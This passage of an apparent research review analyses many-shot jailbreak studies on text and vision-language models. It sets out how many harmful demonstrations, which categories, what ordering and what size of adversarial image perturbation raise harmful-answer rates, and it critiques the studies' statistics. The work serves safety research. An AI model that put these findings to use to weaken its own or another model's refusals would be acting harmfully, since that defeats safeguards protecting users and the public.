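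Safety training may also have taught the models to recognise this particular attack. Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot prompts. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples increased Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers and harmless examples did not, as one would expect. After instruction tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but harmless examples worse.

The rates also rose and fell as examples were added. With harmful pairs and the role-play instruction, Llama-3.1-70B's rate went from 3.1% with no examples to 48.7% with two, back to 4.0% with eight, and up to 84.8% with 512. A power law cannot produce a curve like that, and a study that measured only zero and eight examples would miss the first peak. Kim and colleagues also found that the likelihood of a harmful answer could rise steadily while the model kept refusing, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B. This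 supports the worry about using the power law to forecast attack success.

The two studies also differ on whether varied examples work better. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for examples on many topics over examples on one. They suggest that the models may have already seen material in the public datasets they used, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new examples.

### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

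Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied the content of the examples more systematically by mixing harmful demonstrations with benign ones. The benign demonstrations show ordinary help rather than refusals, so the assistant complies in every example.

This setup separates several things a model might learn. If it learns that the assistant always complies, benign and harmful examples should be interchangeable, and only their total number should matter. If the model already helps with ordinary requests by default, the benign examples add no information, and only the harmful ones should matter. Or both could matter, with the benign examples either adding to the effect of the harmful ones or diluting it.

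Dai and Patel used 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples presented as earlier turns in the conversation. They measured the compliance rate, the share of replies that a classifier does not mark as refusals. This is looser than attack success rate, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. With no examples, the rate was 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7% for OLMo-3.1-32B, 22.4% for Gemma-4-31B and 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

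Dai and Patel first held the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and changed the harmful ratio. For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful ratio, and the differences were statistically significant even with only four examples. GPT-OSS's compliance hardly changed, although there was a detectable effect with the largest prompts. Compliant examples therefore do not all have the same effect on the models. The trends held whether the benign examples came from ordinary chat, harmless questions that sound dangerous, or harmful requests rewritten to be safe.

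They then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. To summarise the results, they fitted

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful + 1) + β₂ log(benign + 1),

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)). A negative β₂ means that benign examples reduce compliance with harmful requests, and a positive one means that they increase it.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of adding benign examples |
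|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Less harmful compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Less harmful compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | None detected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly more harmful compliance |

Assuming natural logarithms, eight benign examples multiply Gemma's odds of compliance by about 0.64, which would lower a 50% rate to 39%. For GPT-OSS, they multiply the odds by only 1.07. Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples make Gemma and Llama act more like the "helpful and harmless" assistant they learned to be. For GPT-OSS, they guess that training covered prompts full of harmful examples but not prompts that mix harmful and benign ones.

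Dai and Patel found that ordinary helpful examples reduced harm, whereas Kim and colleagues found that they raised it from 2% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B. The studies differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the opposite results is that Dai and Patel used the helpful examples alongside harmful ones, where they weakened the harmful pattern. Kim and colleagues put them after a jailbreak instruction, so there was no harmful pattern to weaken.

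### When benign examples stop adding to the harm

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when its behaviour changed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so benign examples increased harmful compliance. Eight of them would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.22. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After it, β₂ was −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. It remained indistinguishable from zero after the final stage, reinforcement learning, which also lowered the overall compliance rate.

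One reading is that supervised training left refusal linked to general cooperativeness, so a run of friendly exchanges made the model both more cooperative and less likely to refuse, and that preference training then separated the two. However, the evidence comes from a single family of models, and the training stages differ in their data as well as their method. The result is a good reason to test other models at intermediate stages, but it doesn't establish that preference optimisation always has this effect.

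### Order, and what the model copies

The order of the examples had a large effect in the same study. With 32 harmful and 32 benign examples, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the real request. Moving them to the start lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Putting them in the middle lowered it about as much, so the effect depended on whether any harmful examples were near the request. GPT-OSS's compliance again barely changed.

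The position of the harmful examples could matter even more when there were fewer of them. When a quarter of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if those came last and between 22% and 32% of the time in the other arrangements. When three quarters were harmful, alternating the two kinds led to slightly more compliance than putting the harmful ones last (72.5% against 68.3%). The main experiments all put the harmful examples last, so their compliance rates are close to the worst case for a given mixture.

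Dai and Patel also tested whether copying the examples' format goes together with copying their compliance. They began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either the neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help, and checked whether the model's reply began the same way.

Llama often copied the examples' opening words even when it refused. It started 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral opening, "Answer:", and 51.5% with the cheerful one. With 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, it copied the neutral opening almost every time. Yet the same mixture without the opening made it comply 10.5 percentage points less often than no examples did. Gemma, by contrast, used the cheerful opening in 52.1% of the replies where it complied and in 0.1% of its refusals. When Gemma refuses, it seems to give a standard reply and ignore the examples' layout.

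The cheerful opening also raised the compliance rate by 9 to 16 points for Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points for Gemma, perhaps because training had made Gemma more likely to refuse when that kind of phrase appears. Picking up a format is therefore poor evidence that a model has become less safe. So is a rise in the likelihood the model assigns to a written-out harmful answer, because part of that rise may come from the format.

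### What to expect when the examples include images

Most of these results suggest that eight examples would have little effect on a well-trained model unless something else in the prompt also encourages harmful output. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, and eight had no effect on any of Kim and colleagues' six models under an ordinary instruction. Zhang and colleagues measured larger rises, of roughly thirty points, in vision-language models, but those prompts also contained adversarial perturbations.

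A few examples can still change how newer models behave. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families with examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area, followed by harmless questions on unrelated subjects. Misaligned answers appeared with as few as two examples. With 16, they made up between 1% and 24% of replies, depending on the model and the area. Larger models were typically more susceptible. These results show that a few examples in one area can affect answers on other subjects, but the percentages are not attack success rates, because the questions were harmless.

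A model whose safety training consisted mostly of written requests may be less reluctant to answer a harmful request that depends on a picture, and fewer examples would then be enough to make it comply. Pictures may also strengthen each example by making the harmful pattern more obvious. But dos Santos and colleagues found that vision-language models attend mostly to the text of their examples, in which case adding pictures might do little besides making the prompt longer. Eight pictures usually add a few thousand tokens at most, far short of the lengths at which Kim and colleagues saw safety collapse under an ordinary instruction.

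The shape of the curve may be similar for multimodal attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fitted to some of their measurements predicted the others well for text, image and mixed attacks. Because such a curve is nearly flat at first and then steep, eight examples would barely affect a model that starts on the flat part but could have a large effect on one that starts near the steep part.

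## Do harmful examples make vision-language models less safe, and by how much per example?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026. They put up to twelve harmful demonstrations before a prohibited request and counted how often seven vision-language models gave a harmful answer. In the tests with altered images, eight demonstrations raised the attack success rate by 27 to 33 points in every model, an average of 3.4 to 4.1 points per example. The examples may account for only part of that increase, because the prompts also contained adversarial perturbations.

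Five of the models, Kimi-VL-A3B and four sizes of Qwen3-VL, have public weights. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are closed and available only through their developers' services. Zhang and colleagues ran an image attack that alters the pictures, a text attack that alters the wording, and a mixed attack that alters both. Their standard prompt had eight demonstrations, all harmful, from four categories of harm. GPT-5 judged the replies, and each result is the average of five runs.

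### From zero to twelve examples

The image attack gave these success rates. The last three columns divide the increase in each interval by the number of examples added.

| Model | 0 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 12 shots | Points per example, 0–4 | 4–8 | 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.2% | 51.4% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
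| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3% | 49.2% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.8% | 45.9% | 51.9% | 63.4% | 5.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 23.9% | 44.0% | 51.3% | 63.0% | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 33.6% | 44.5% | 52.2% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.5% | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The first four examples added the most, at 4 to 6 points each, while later ones added 1 to 3. The gains shrank steadily in four of the models, but in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B the last four examples added more than the four before them. All seven rates were still rising at twelve examples, so the study does not show where they would level off.

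Larger Qwen models were safer at every shot count, but examples affected them just as much. The 2B model's rate was 15.3 points above the 30B model's with no examples and 15.7 points above it with eight. (The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so the contrast in size is smaller than the names suggest.)

Comparing percentage-point increases can be misleading when models start from different rates, because a model that already answers most requests has less room to get worse. Odds, the ratio of harmful answers to all others, partly avoid this problem. Eight examples multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by between 3.4 and 4.3 in all seven models, with the largest increase in GPT-5.4, the safest model at the start. This resembles what Anil and colleagues found in text-only models, where safety training changed the starting point but not the slope.

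With eight examples, the text attack succeeded 53.1% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 35.7% on GPT-5.4 and 40.1% on Gemini. The image attack's success rates were 1 to 9 points higher across the seven models. This difference does not show that pictures make an example more persuasive, because changes to pixels and changes to wording can't be matched on a common scale.

Combining the two attacks helped mostly when there were no examples. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the mixed attack's rate was 9.1 points higher than the image attack's with no examples, but only 0.9 points higher with eight examples.

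### One or two examples did little

The tests described so far go straight from zero examples to four. Zhang and colleagues also spread the demonstrations over the turns of a conversation, and there they tried one and two examples as well. A conversation with no demonstrations is just the bare request, so the zero-shot rates from the first table can serve as the starting point for the image attack:

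| Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38.2% | 25.5% | 34.0% | 46.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3% | 24.0% | 29.0% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.8% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 41.2% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 15.3% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 42.5% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first four examples raised the rate by an average of 5.7 points each. The increase was uneven, at least in conversations, with the first two examples adding less than 3 points in total and the next two adding 18.

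The attack success rate was lower with one harmful example than with none in ten of the twelve combinations of these four models and three attacks, and the rate for Qwen3-VL-2B fell by nearly 13 points. Zhang and colleagues describe attack success as rising with each increase in shot count, but they do not compare the conversation results with the zero-shot ones. One harmful exchange might make a model more likely to refuse. The two sets of tests might also differ in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

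The jump between two and four examples may partly reflect a wider variety of harms. The demonstrations were meant to come from four harm categories, but two examples can cover at most two of them.

With eight examples, the image attack succeeded less often as a conversation than as a single prompt in all seven models, by 2 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how much harmful evidence has accumulated, not on where it appears. Their results fit the claim about amount better than the claim about position. In text-only models, Dai and Patel found that moving the harmful examples away from the final request could lower compliance substantially.

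Longer conversations can also make models less safe, even without demonstrations. *SafeMT* (2025) reports that multimodal models generally gave harmful responses more often as dialogues grew longer. In the Gemma-3 family, the rate rose especially sharply between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue. A fair test of demonstrations in a conversation therefore needs a harmless conversation of the same length for comparison.

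### Benign examples and the variety of harm

Zhang and colleagues next kept the total at eight demonstrations and changed the harmful ratio. The image attack gave these results:

| Model | No examples | 2 harmful, 6 benign | 4 harmful, 4 benign | 6 harmful, 2 benign | 8 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3% | 27.1% | 40.8% | 52.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
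| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.7% | 19.3% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 47.1% |

With two harmful examples among six benign ones, Qwen3-VL-8B produced unsafe outputs at almost the same rate as it did zero-shot. The other six models also stayed within 2 points of their zero-shot rates.

Two harmful examples had little effect even on their own, so the benign examples had little to cancel out. In the conversation tests, adding six benign examples to two harmful ones lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 29.0% to 24.7% and GPT-5.4's from 17.0% to 15.5%.

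Benign examples had a larger effect when the prompt contained four harmful ones. In the single-prompt tests, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 49.2% with four harmful examples to 40.8% when the prompt also contained four benign ones. Across the seven models, the reduction was between 3 and 8 percentage points.

The mixed prompts also help rule out length as the main cause. Kim and colleagues found that meaningless filler could weaken the safety of text-only models, and Zhang and colleagues did not test neutral material of equal length for comparison. But if length alone made a prompt with eight demonstrations harmful, the one with six benign examples should also have raised the attack success rate, and it didn't.

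That argument has a gap, because benign examples could have offset an effect of length. This is more plausible if the examples showed refusals than if they showed ordinary help, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which they used in these tests. That omission also makes their results hard to compare with those of Dai and Patel, who used only ordinary help.

The variety of harmful examples mattered about as much as their number. With eight examples from one category of harm, the image attack succeeded 46.4% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 31.0% on GPT-5.4 and 31.2% on Gemini. With eight examples from eight categories, the rates were 62.0%, 46.1% and 48.5%. For five of the seven models, four examples from different categories raised the rate more than eight from a single category did.

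Text-only studies disagree about whether more varied harmful examples have a larger effect. The table above doesn't separate variety from number, because a prompt with two harmful examples covers at most two categories, so lowering the harmful ratio to a quarter reduced both. In these data, a fifth example of the same kind of harm adds less than an example of a new kind, so there is no fixed effect per example.

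### What the perturbations contribute

The perturbations covered the final request as well as the demonstrations, so GPT-5.4's zero-shot rate of 15.8% is the success rate of an attack without examples. The standard image attack could change each of a pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by up to 16.

Larger perturbations to the pictures made the attack more successful. When Zhang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 8 to 64 with eight examples in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from 49.1% to 69.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 39.9% to 53.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 41.7% to 58.1% for Gemini. They did not test unperturbed pictures. The success rates would probably be lower with those, but we can't tell from these results how much eight unperturbed harmful examples would raise them, if at all.

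The image attack alters one picture at zero shots and nine at eight shots, so each added example brings another altered picture as well as another harmful answer. Two comparisons would separate their effects. One would use the same harmful demonstrations and requests with clean pictures, and the other would keep the altered pictures but replace the harmful answers with harmless ones.

Perturbations may also explain why eight harmful examples had a large effect in the multimodal study but none in the ordinary-instruction tests by Kim and colleagues. The choice of requests matters too. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that their models had refused when asked plainly, while the models in the multimodal study answered 16% to 38% of the altered requests without any examples. Harmful examples should have a larger effect on a model that already refuses inconsistently.

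### Do altered images work on closed models?

An image attack of this kind normally uses gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's output. Computing them requires the model's weights, which aren't public for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on MiniGPT-4, an older open model, and used them on the closed models. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that a perturbation made for one model also affects another.

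There is good reason to doubt that an image made to jailbreak one vision-language model would work on another. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They computed images intended to make a model answer many different harmful requests. The images always worked on the model they were made for but almost never on another. It did not help if the two models shared an image encoder or language model, or if the image was made against eight models at once.

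Schaeffer and colleagues had some success transferring images only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical weights and differed slightly in their training data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the original model was about 87.5%. Continued training of the same model gradually removed the effect. They explicitly do not claim that transfer is impossible.

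Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for why an image perturbation that works on one vision-language model may fail on another. All language models receive the same words, but each vision-language model converts a picture into its own internal features. A perturbation works mainly by changing those features, which may be arranged quite differently in another model.

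Two simple networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently to changes in their internal features. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal features and w is the weight given to each. The second uses features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that rearranges the features. The Qs cancel, so any change to the input x affects both outputs equally. But adding a perturbation δ directly to the features changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

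Those two changes are usually very different. If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network affects the second only about √(2/(πH)) times as much on average, ignoring direction. For H = 4,096 features, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to help or harm the second network.

Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments, because real models differ by more than a rotation. Text suffixes computed against two vision-language models worked on others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Perturbations inserted directly into a language model's internal inputs mostly failed on other models, except for versions of the same model. Attacks that altered image features after the connector, where the language model receives them, did transfer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the connectors are the main reason ordinary image attacks don't transfer.

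Other studies report more success with closed models. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images computed on Qwen-VL produced harmful answers from GPT-4o 17.0% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%, averaged over four benchmarks. With an earlier method, the rates for the same three models were 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6%. The prompts contained no demonstrations. Cui, Li and colleagues agree in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) that existing gradient-based attacks transfer poorly, but they report strong transfer with a method designed to avoid overfitting the perturbation to one model.

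*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) is the closest parallel because it also transferred an attack from MiniGPT-4 to a closed model, Gemini. The attack's success rate on Gemini rose from 2% to 41% on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. However, the attack changed the written prompt as well as the picture, and text attacks transfer more easily, so the picture may account for little of the increase.

Transfer therefore depends on the method, and the negative results are strongest for the simple approach of computing a perturbation on one unrelated model. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used that approach, but larger perturbations still produced more harmful answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The perturbations may have transferred better than the earlier studies would predict. Zhang and colleagues' setup differs from that of Schaeffer and colleagues, who used a single image with no harmful examples.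 Alternatively, heavy noise may have made dangerous pictures harder to recognise, which would not require transfer.

If the perturbations had no effect on GPT-5.4, the harmful examples alone raised its rate of unsafe outputs from 15.8% to 44.5%. That would be no less worrying, because an attacker would not need to alter anything. If the perturbations did have an effect, they may account for part of the increase.

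Zhang and colleagues describe their text attack as a perturbation of token embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. The paper doesn't explain how the perturbations reached GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which are closed models whose services accept words but not embeddings. The perturbations may have been converted back into text. Without that explanation, the text and mixed results for these two models are harder to interpret than the image results.

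### Which requests did the models receive?

Zhang and colleagues say their main test requests come from SafetyBench and cover 13 prohibited scenarios, but the benchmark they cite does not fit that description. *SafetyBench* (2023) has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, which test whether a model can pick the right answer rather than whether it will carry out a harmful request.

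The requests probably came from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which was built for multimodal models. It has the same 13 scenarios in the same order as the description. Zhang and colleagues also shorten "Legal Advice" to LO and "Malware" to MG, which match MM-SafetyBench's "Legal Opinion" and "Malware Generation". The source isn't certain, because Liu and colleagues took the scenarios from earlier work that other datasets could also have used.

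The benchmark matters because some of its scenarios are much less alarming than others. Five cover political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions. Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on these requests with no picture and no attack, and counted between 79% and 95% of its answers as unsafe, depending on the scenario, compared with under 4% for hate speech. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) found a similar pattern in five open models, whose answers to plain text requests in these five scenarios were harmless less than 15% of the time on average.

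These five scenarios account for 708 of MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions, or 42%. If Zhang and colleagues kept those proportions, a model could reach any zero-shot rate in the first table by giving legal, financial and similar advice, without helping anyone write malware or commit fraud.

The five milder scenarios alone can't account for the eight-shot rates. Even if Qwen3-VL-8B had answered every question in those five, it would still have had to give harmful answers to at least 27% of the requests in the other eight to reach its 57.7% rate. For GPT-5.4, at 44.5%, that minimum is only about 4%. Zhang and colleagues don't report results by scenario, so the actual split is unknown.

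The high rate of harmful answers does not seem to be limited to the milder scenarios. With the same eight-example image attack, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 57.1% of the requests in AdvBench, which contains openly harmful instructions rather than ordinary requests for advice, and to 59.2% of those in JailbreakBench, another collection of prohibited requests. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of examples on these two benchmarks, so the results confirm the high rate at eight examples but not the rise from zero examples.

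Newer models may also answer the milder questions in a way that a judge accepts. In *Defense-to-Attack*, the basic attack on Gemini succeeded on only 1.19% of MM-SafetyBench requests, which could not happen if the judge counted nearly all legal and financial advice as harmful. Results depend heavily on how strictly a judge reads the rules. Zhang and colleagues left that to GPT-5 and report no check against human ratings.

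In MM-SafetyBench, moving the key phrase of each request from the text into a picture raised LLaVA-1.5's average rate of unsafe outputs from 41.0% to 72.1%. This increase of about 31 points, from a single picture and no demonstrations, is roughly what eight demonstrations added in the newer models.

### Standard deviations that repeat

Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation over five runs for each result. Many of these values recur to two decimal places in different experiments. In five pairs of conditions, the standard deviations match for all seven models:

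| Attack | One condition | Another condition with the same seven standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Image | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful |
| Image | Twelve demonstrations | Largest perturbation |
| Text | Four demonstrations | Examples from two categories |
| Text | Twelve demonstrations | Largest perturbation |
| Mixed | Twelve demonstrations | Largest perturbation |

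In the first pair, for example, both sets of values are 1.80, 2.62, 2.10, 1.74, 1.23, 1.02 and 0.88, although the average rates differ. Some repetition is normal because several of the paper's tables include the standard eight-example experiment, but these pairs describe different experiments. Seven matches in a row would be extremely unlikely if each set came from its own runs.

A copying mistake made while preparing the tables could have caused these matches, in which case the averages may be correct. The paper doesn't mention the matches, and they don't establish what happened. However, they make these standard deviations unreliable for judging small differences, such as the 0.8 points between Qwen3-VL-8B's rates with no examples and with two harmful examples among eight.

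Even correct standard deviations would leave out some uncertainty, because they measure how much results vary when the same test is rerun, not how much they would change with a different set of requests. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many requests they used. With the 168 questions in MM-SafetyBench's small version, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.9 points from the choice of questions alone. With all 1,680, it would be about 1.2 points. An increase of thirty points is large compared with either error, but the changes in the gain per example from one interval to the next are much less certain.

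### The missing second study

As of December 2026, no other published study appears to have measured how the rate of harmful answers from vision-language models changes with the number of demonstrations. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DMN*, point out that earlier attacks on multimodal models used only a single image. This may be one reason for the gap, since a single image leaves no room for a series of examples with pictures.

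The nearest comparison is in *Visual Contextual Attack* (2025), which places invented conversation turns before a harmful request about a picture. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 36% of the time without those turns and 50% with them. The 14-point difference shows that invented context can weaken a multimodal model's refusals, but not how much each demonstration contributes, because the comparison adds or removes the whole conversation at once.

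## Why would a few examples outweigh safety training?

The leading explanation is that each example serves as evidence of how the assistant in the text behaves. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible, so enough examples can outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for multimodal models, but their data support the general idea better than the exact formula.

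### Examples as evidence

The idea goes back to Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They asked why a model trained only to predict the next word can pick up a task from a prompt.

One explanation is that the examples point a model to a pattern it learned from its training text. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document the text comes from. The same skill works on a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

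Bayes' rule describes this kind of inference. Given the prompt, the probability of a document type is proportional to how common that type was in training multiplied by how likely the prompt is in a document of that type. The second factor is roughly a product with one term per example. So if one type makes each example even slightly less likely than another type does, its relative probability shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate.

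Xie and colleagues proved that a model given enough examples will identify the right type, if each example reveals enough about it. That information has to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural layout, since a real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that a simple random process generated the data. Small networks trained on such data performed better with more examples and with longer ones. These results show that examples can work as evidence, but not that they do so in a commercial chat model.

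### A safe mode and a harmful mode

Zhang and colleagues replace the many document types with two modes of behaviour, safe (s) and harmful (h). Before any demonstrations, the harmful mode has probability λ, which safety training makes small. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(h | C) / P(s | C)] = log [λ / (1 − λ)] + Σ log [P(dᵢ | h) / P(dᵢ | s)].

Here C is the set of demonstrations and dᵢ is the i-th one. (In the full version, the probability of each demonstration also depends on the ones before it.) The left side is the log-odds of the harmful mode. Each term in the sum compares how likely a demonstration is under the two modes. A compliant answer to a request for malware is more likely under the harmful mode, so its term is positive.

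If each of k harmful demonstrations adds the same amount, α, the log-odds are

L = log [λ / (1 − λ)] + kα,

and the probability of the harmful mode is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the power law for text-only models.)

In this theory, safety training reduces the odds of harmful behaviour once, while every example multiplies them again. Suppose λ is 1% and α is 1, so each example is about 2.7 times as likely under the harmful mode. The probability of that mode then rises from 1% to 36% after four examples and 97% after eight. Cutting λ to 0.1% lowers L by only 2.3, which two or three more examples would cancel.

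Even in the harmful mode, a model may not answer every request harmfully. If the chance of a harmful answer is p_h in the harmful mode and p_s in the safe mode, the overall chance is

P = p_s + (p_h − p_s) · P(h | C).

The attack success rate can therefore never go below p_s or above p_h. Between those limits it follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate.

A benign example is more likely under the safe mode, so it lowers the log-odds of the unsafe mode by an amount β, while a harmful example raises them by α. If a share r of the k examples is harmful, the total change is k[rα − (1 − r)β], which is positive only when r is greater than β/(α + β).

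In the theory, harmful examples have less combined effect when they are similar. Each pair reduces that effect by a penalty, γ, which grows with their similarity. Eight examples about fraud should therefore have less effect than eight about different kinds of harm.

### How well do the tests support two modes?

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether two is the right number of modes. They recorded the hidden states (the network's internal values) of Qwen3-VL-8B as it responded to prompts with different demonstrations. They then compressed this data and fitted one to four bell-shaped clusters to it. To compare the fits, they used the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of clusters and gives better models lower scores. Two clusters scored best, at 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

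The paper doesn't report whether harmful answers fall mainly in one of the two clusters, so the clusters may not be a safe mode and a harmful mode. Hidden states can also split for other reasons. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found that hidden states in three older vision-language models separated clearly by whether the prompt contained a picture. Even if the clusters matched refusals and harmful answers perfectly, that would be weak evidence for this theory, since a network about to refuse will be in a different state from one about to comply, whatever the cause.

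In the other test, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their attack success rates and used it to predict the rest. The curve gives the log-odds of a successful attack as a weighted sum of the number of harmful examples, the harmful ratio, the strength of the perturbation and the number of harm categories, with the weights fitted to the data. Its root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, was 3.5 percentage points.

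That is accurate enough to be useful, but it is only weak evidence that the theory is right. The held-out results came from the same set of experiments as the fitted ones, and the paper doesn't compare the curve with any alternative. For the image attack on Qwen3-VL-8B, an S-shaped curve and a straight line through the rates at 0, 4, 8 and 12 examples both miss by a little over 4 points. The rates run from 26% to 65%, and an S-shaped curve is nearly straight over that range.

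### Do examples add equal amounts?

The fitted curve and the simplest version of the theory both assume that every harmful example adds the same amount to the log-odds. The image attack on Qwen3-VL-8B contradicts this:

| | 0 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 12 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 26.3% | 49.2% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Log-odds | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds added per example since the previous column | – | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
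| Rate if every example added 0.25 | 26.3% | 49.2% | 72% | 88% |

In one model, the first four examples add about 0.25 each and the later ones about 0.08. The other six models show the same pattern, and across all seven, each of the first four examples adds 0.17 to 0.26 on average and each of the next eight adds 0.08 to 0.10.

A ceiling could explain part of the slowdown. If p_h is below 1, the attack success rate flattens as it approaches p_h, even while the harmful mode is still becoming more likely. Qwen3-VL-8B's highest rate in any test was 70.4%, so its ceiling can't be much lower than that. With p_h at 71% and p_s at zero, the three steps become 0.34, 0.16 and 0.23 per example. They are closer together, but the middle one is still less than half the first.

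Models may answer some of the milder requests even in the safe mode, which would raise the floor, p_s, above zero and make the mismatch worse. If p_s were 20% and there were no ceiling, the first four examples would add nearly 0.5 each and the later ones about 0.1.

The perturbation of the final request is also an unlikely explanation. It is present at every shot count, so if it adds to the log-odds, it raises the starting point and leaves the steps unchanged. It could change the steps if its effect is different after a run of altered examples. The perturbation might also make a dangerous picture harder to recognise, but that would raise the floor and so widen the gap.

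Redundancy is a more promising explanation. The standard prompts cover four categories of harm, so the fifth and later examples probably repeat a category. When Zhang and colleagues drew eight examples from eight categories, the rate rose from 57.7% to 62.0%. Each example beyond the fourth then added about 0.13. Avoiding repeats therefore makes later examples more effective, but they still have only about half the effect of early ones.

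The exact penalty in the theory doesn't fit either. Because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of examples, each round of four examples should add less than the one before by a fixed amount, if each round includes one example from every category. The first two rounds added 1.00 and 0.34, so the third should have subtracted about 0.31 and lowered the rate to 50%, but the rate rose to 65%.

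A formula from text-only research does better. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let evidence accumulate more slowly as examples are added:

L = b + c · k^q,

where b is the starting log-odds, c sets the strength of the examples, and q is between 0 and 1. Each example adds less than the one before but never subtracts. Fitted to Qwen3-VL-8B's rates at zero, four and eight examples, this gives a q of about 0.42 and predicts 63.6% at twelve, close to the measured 65.0%.

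One good prediction is limited support, and the formula is inaccurate when there are few examples. It predicts a rate of 38% after a single example, but in the conversation tests one harmful example gave 24%, slightly below the zero-shot rate. The change of layout is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the conversation and single-prompt rates at four examples were only 2 points apart. None of these formulas explains why the first example or two had so little effect.

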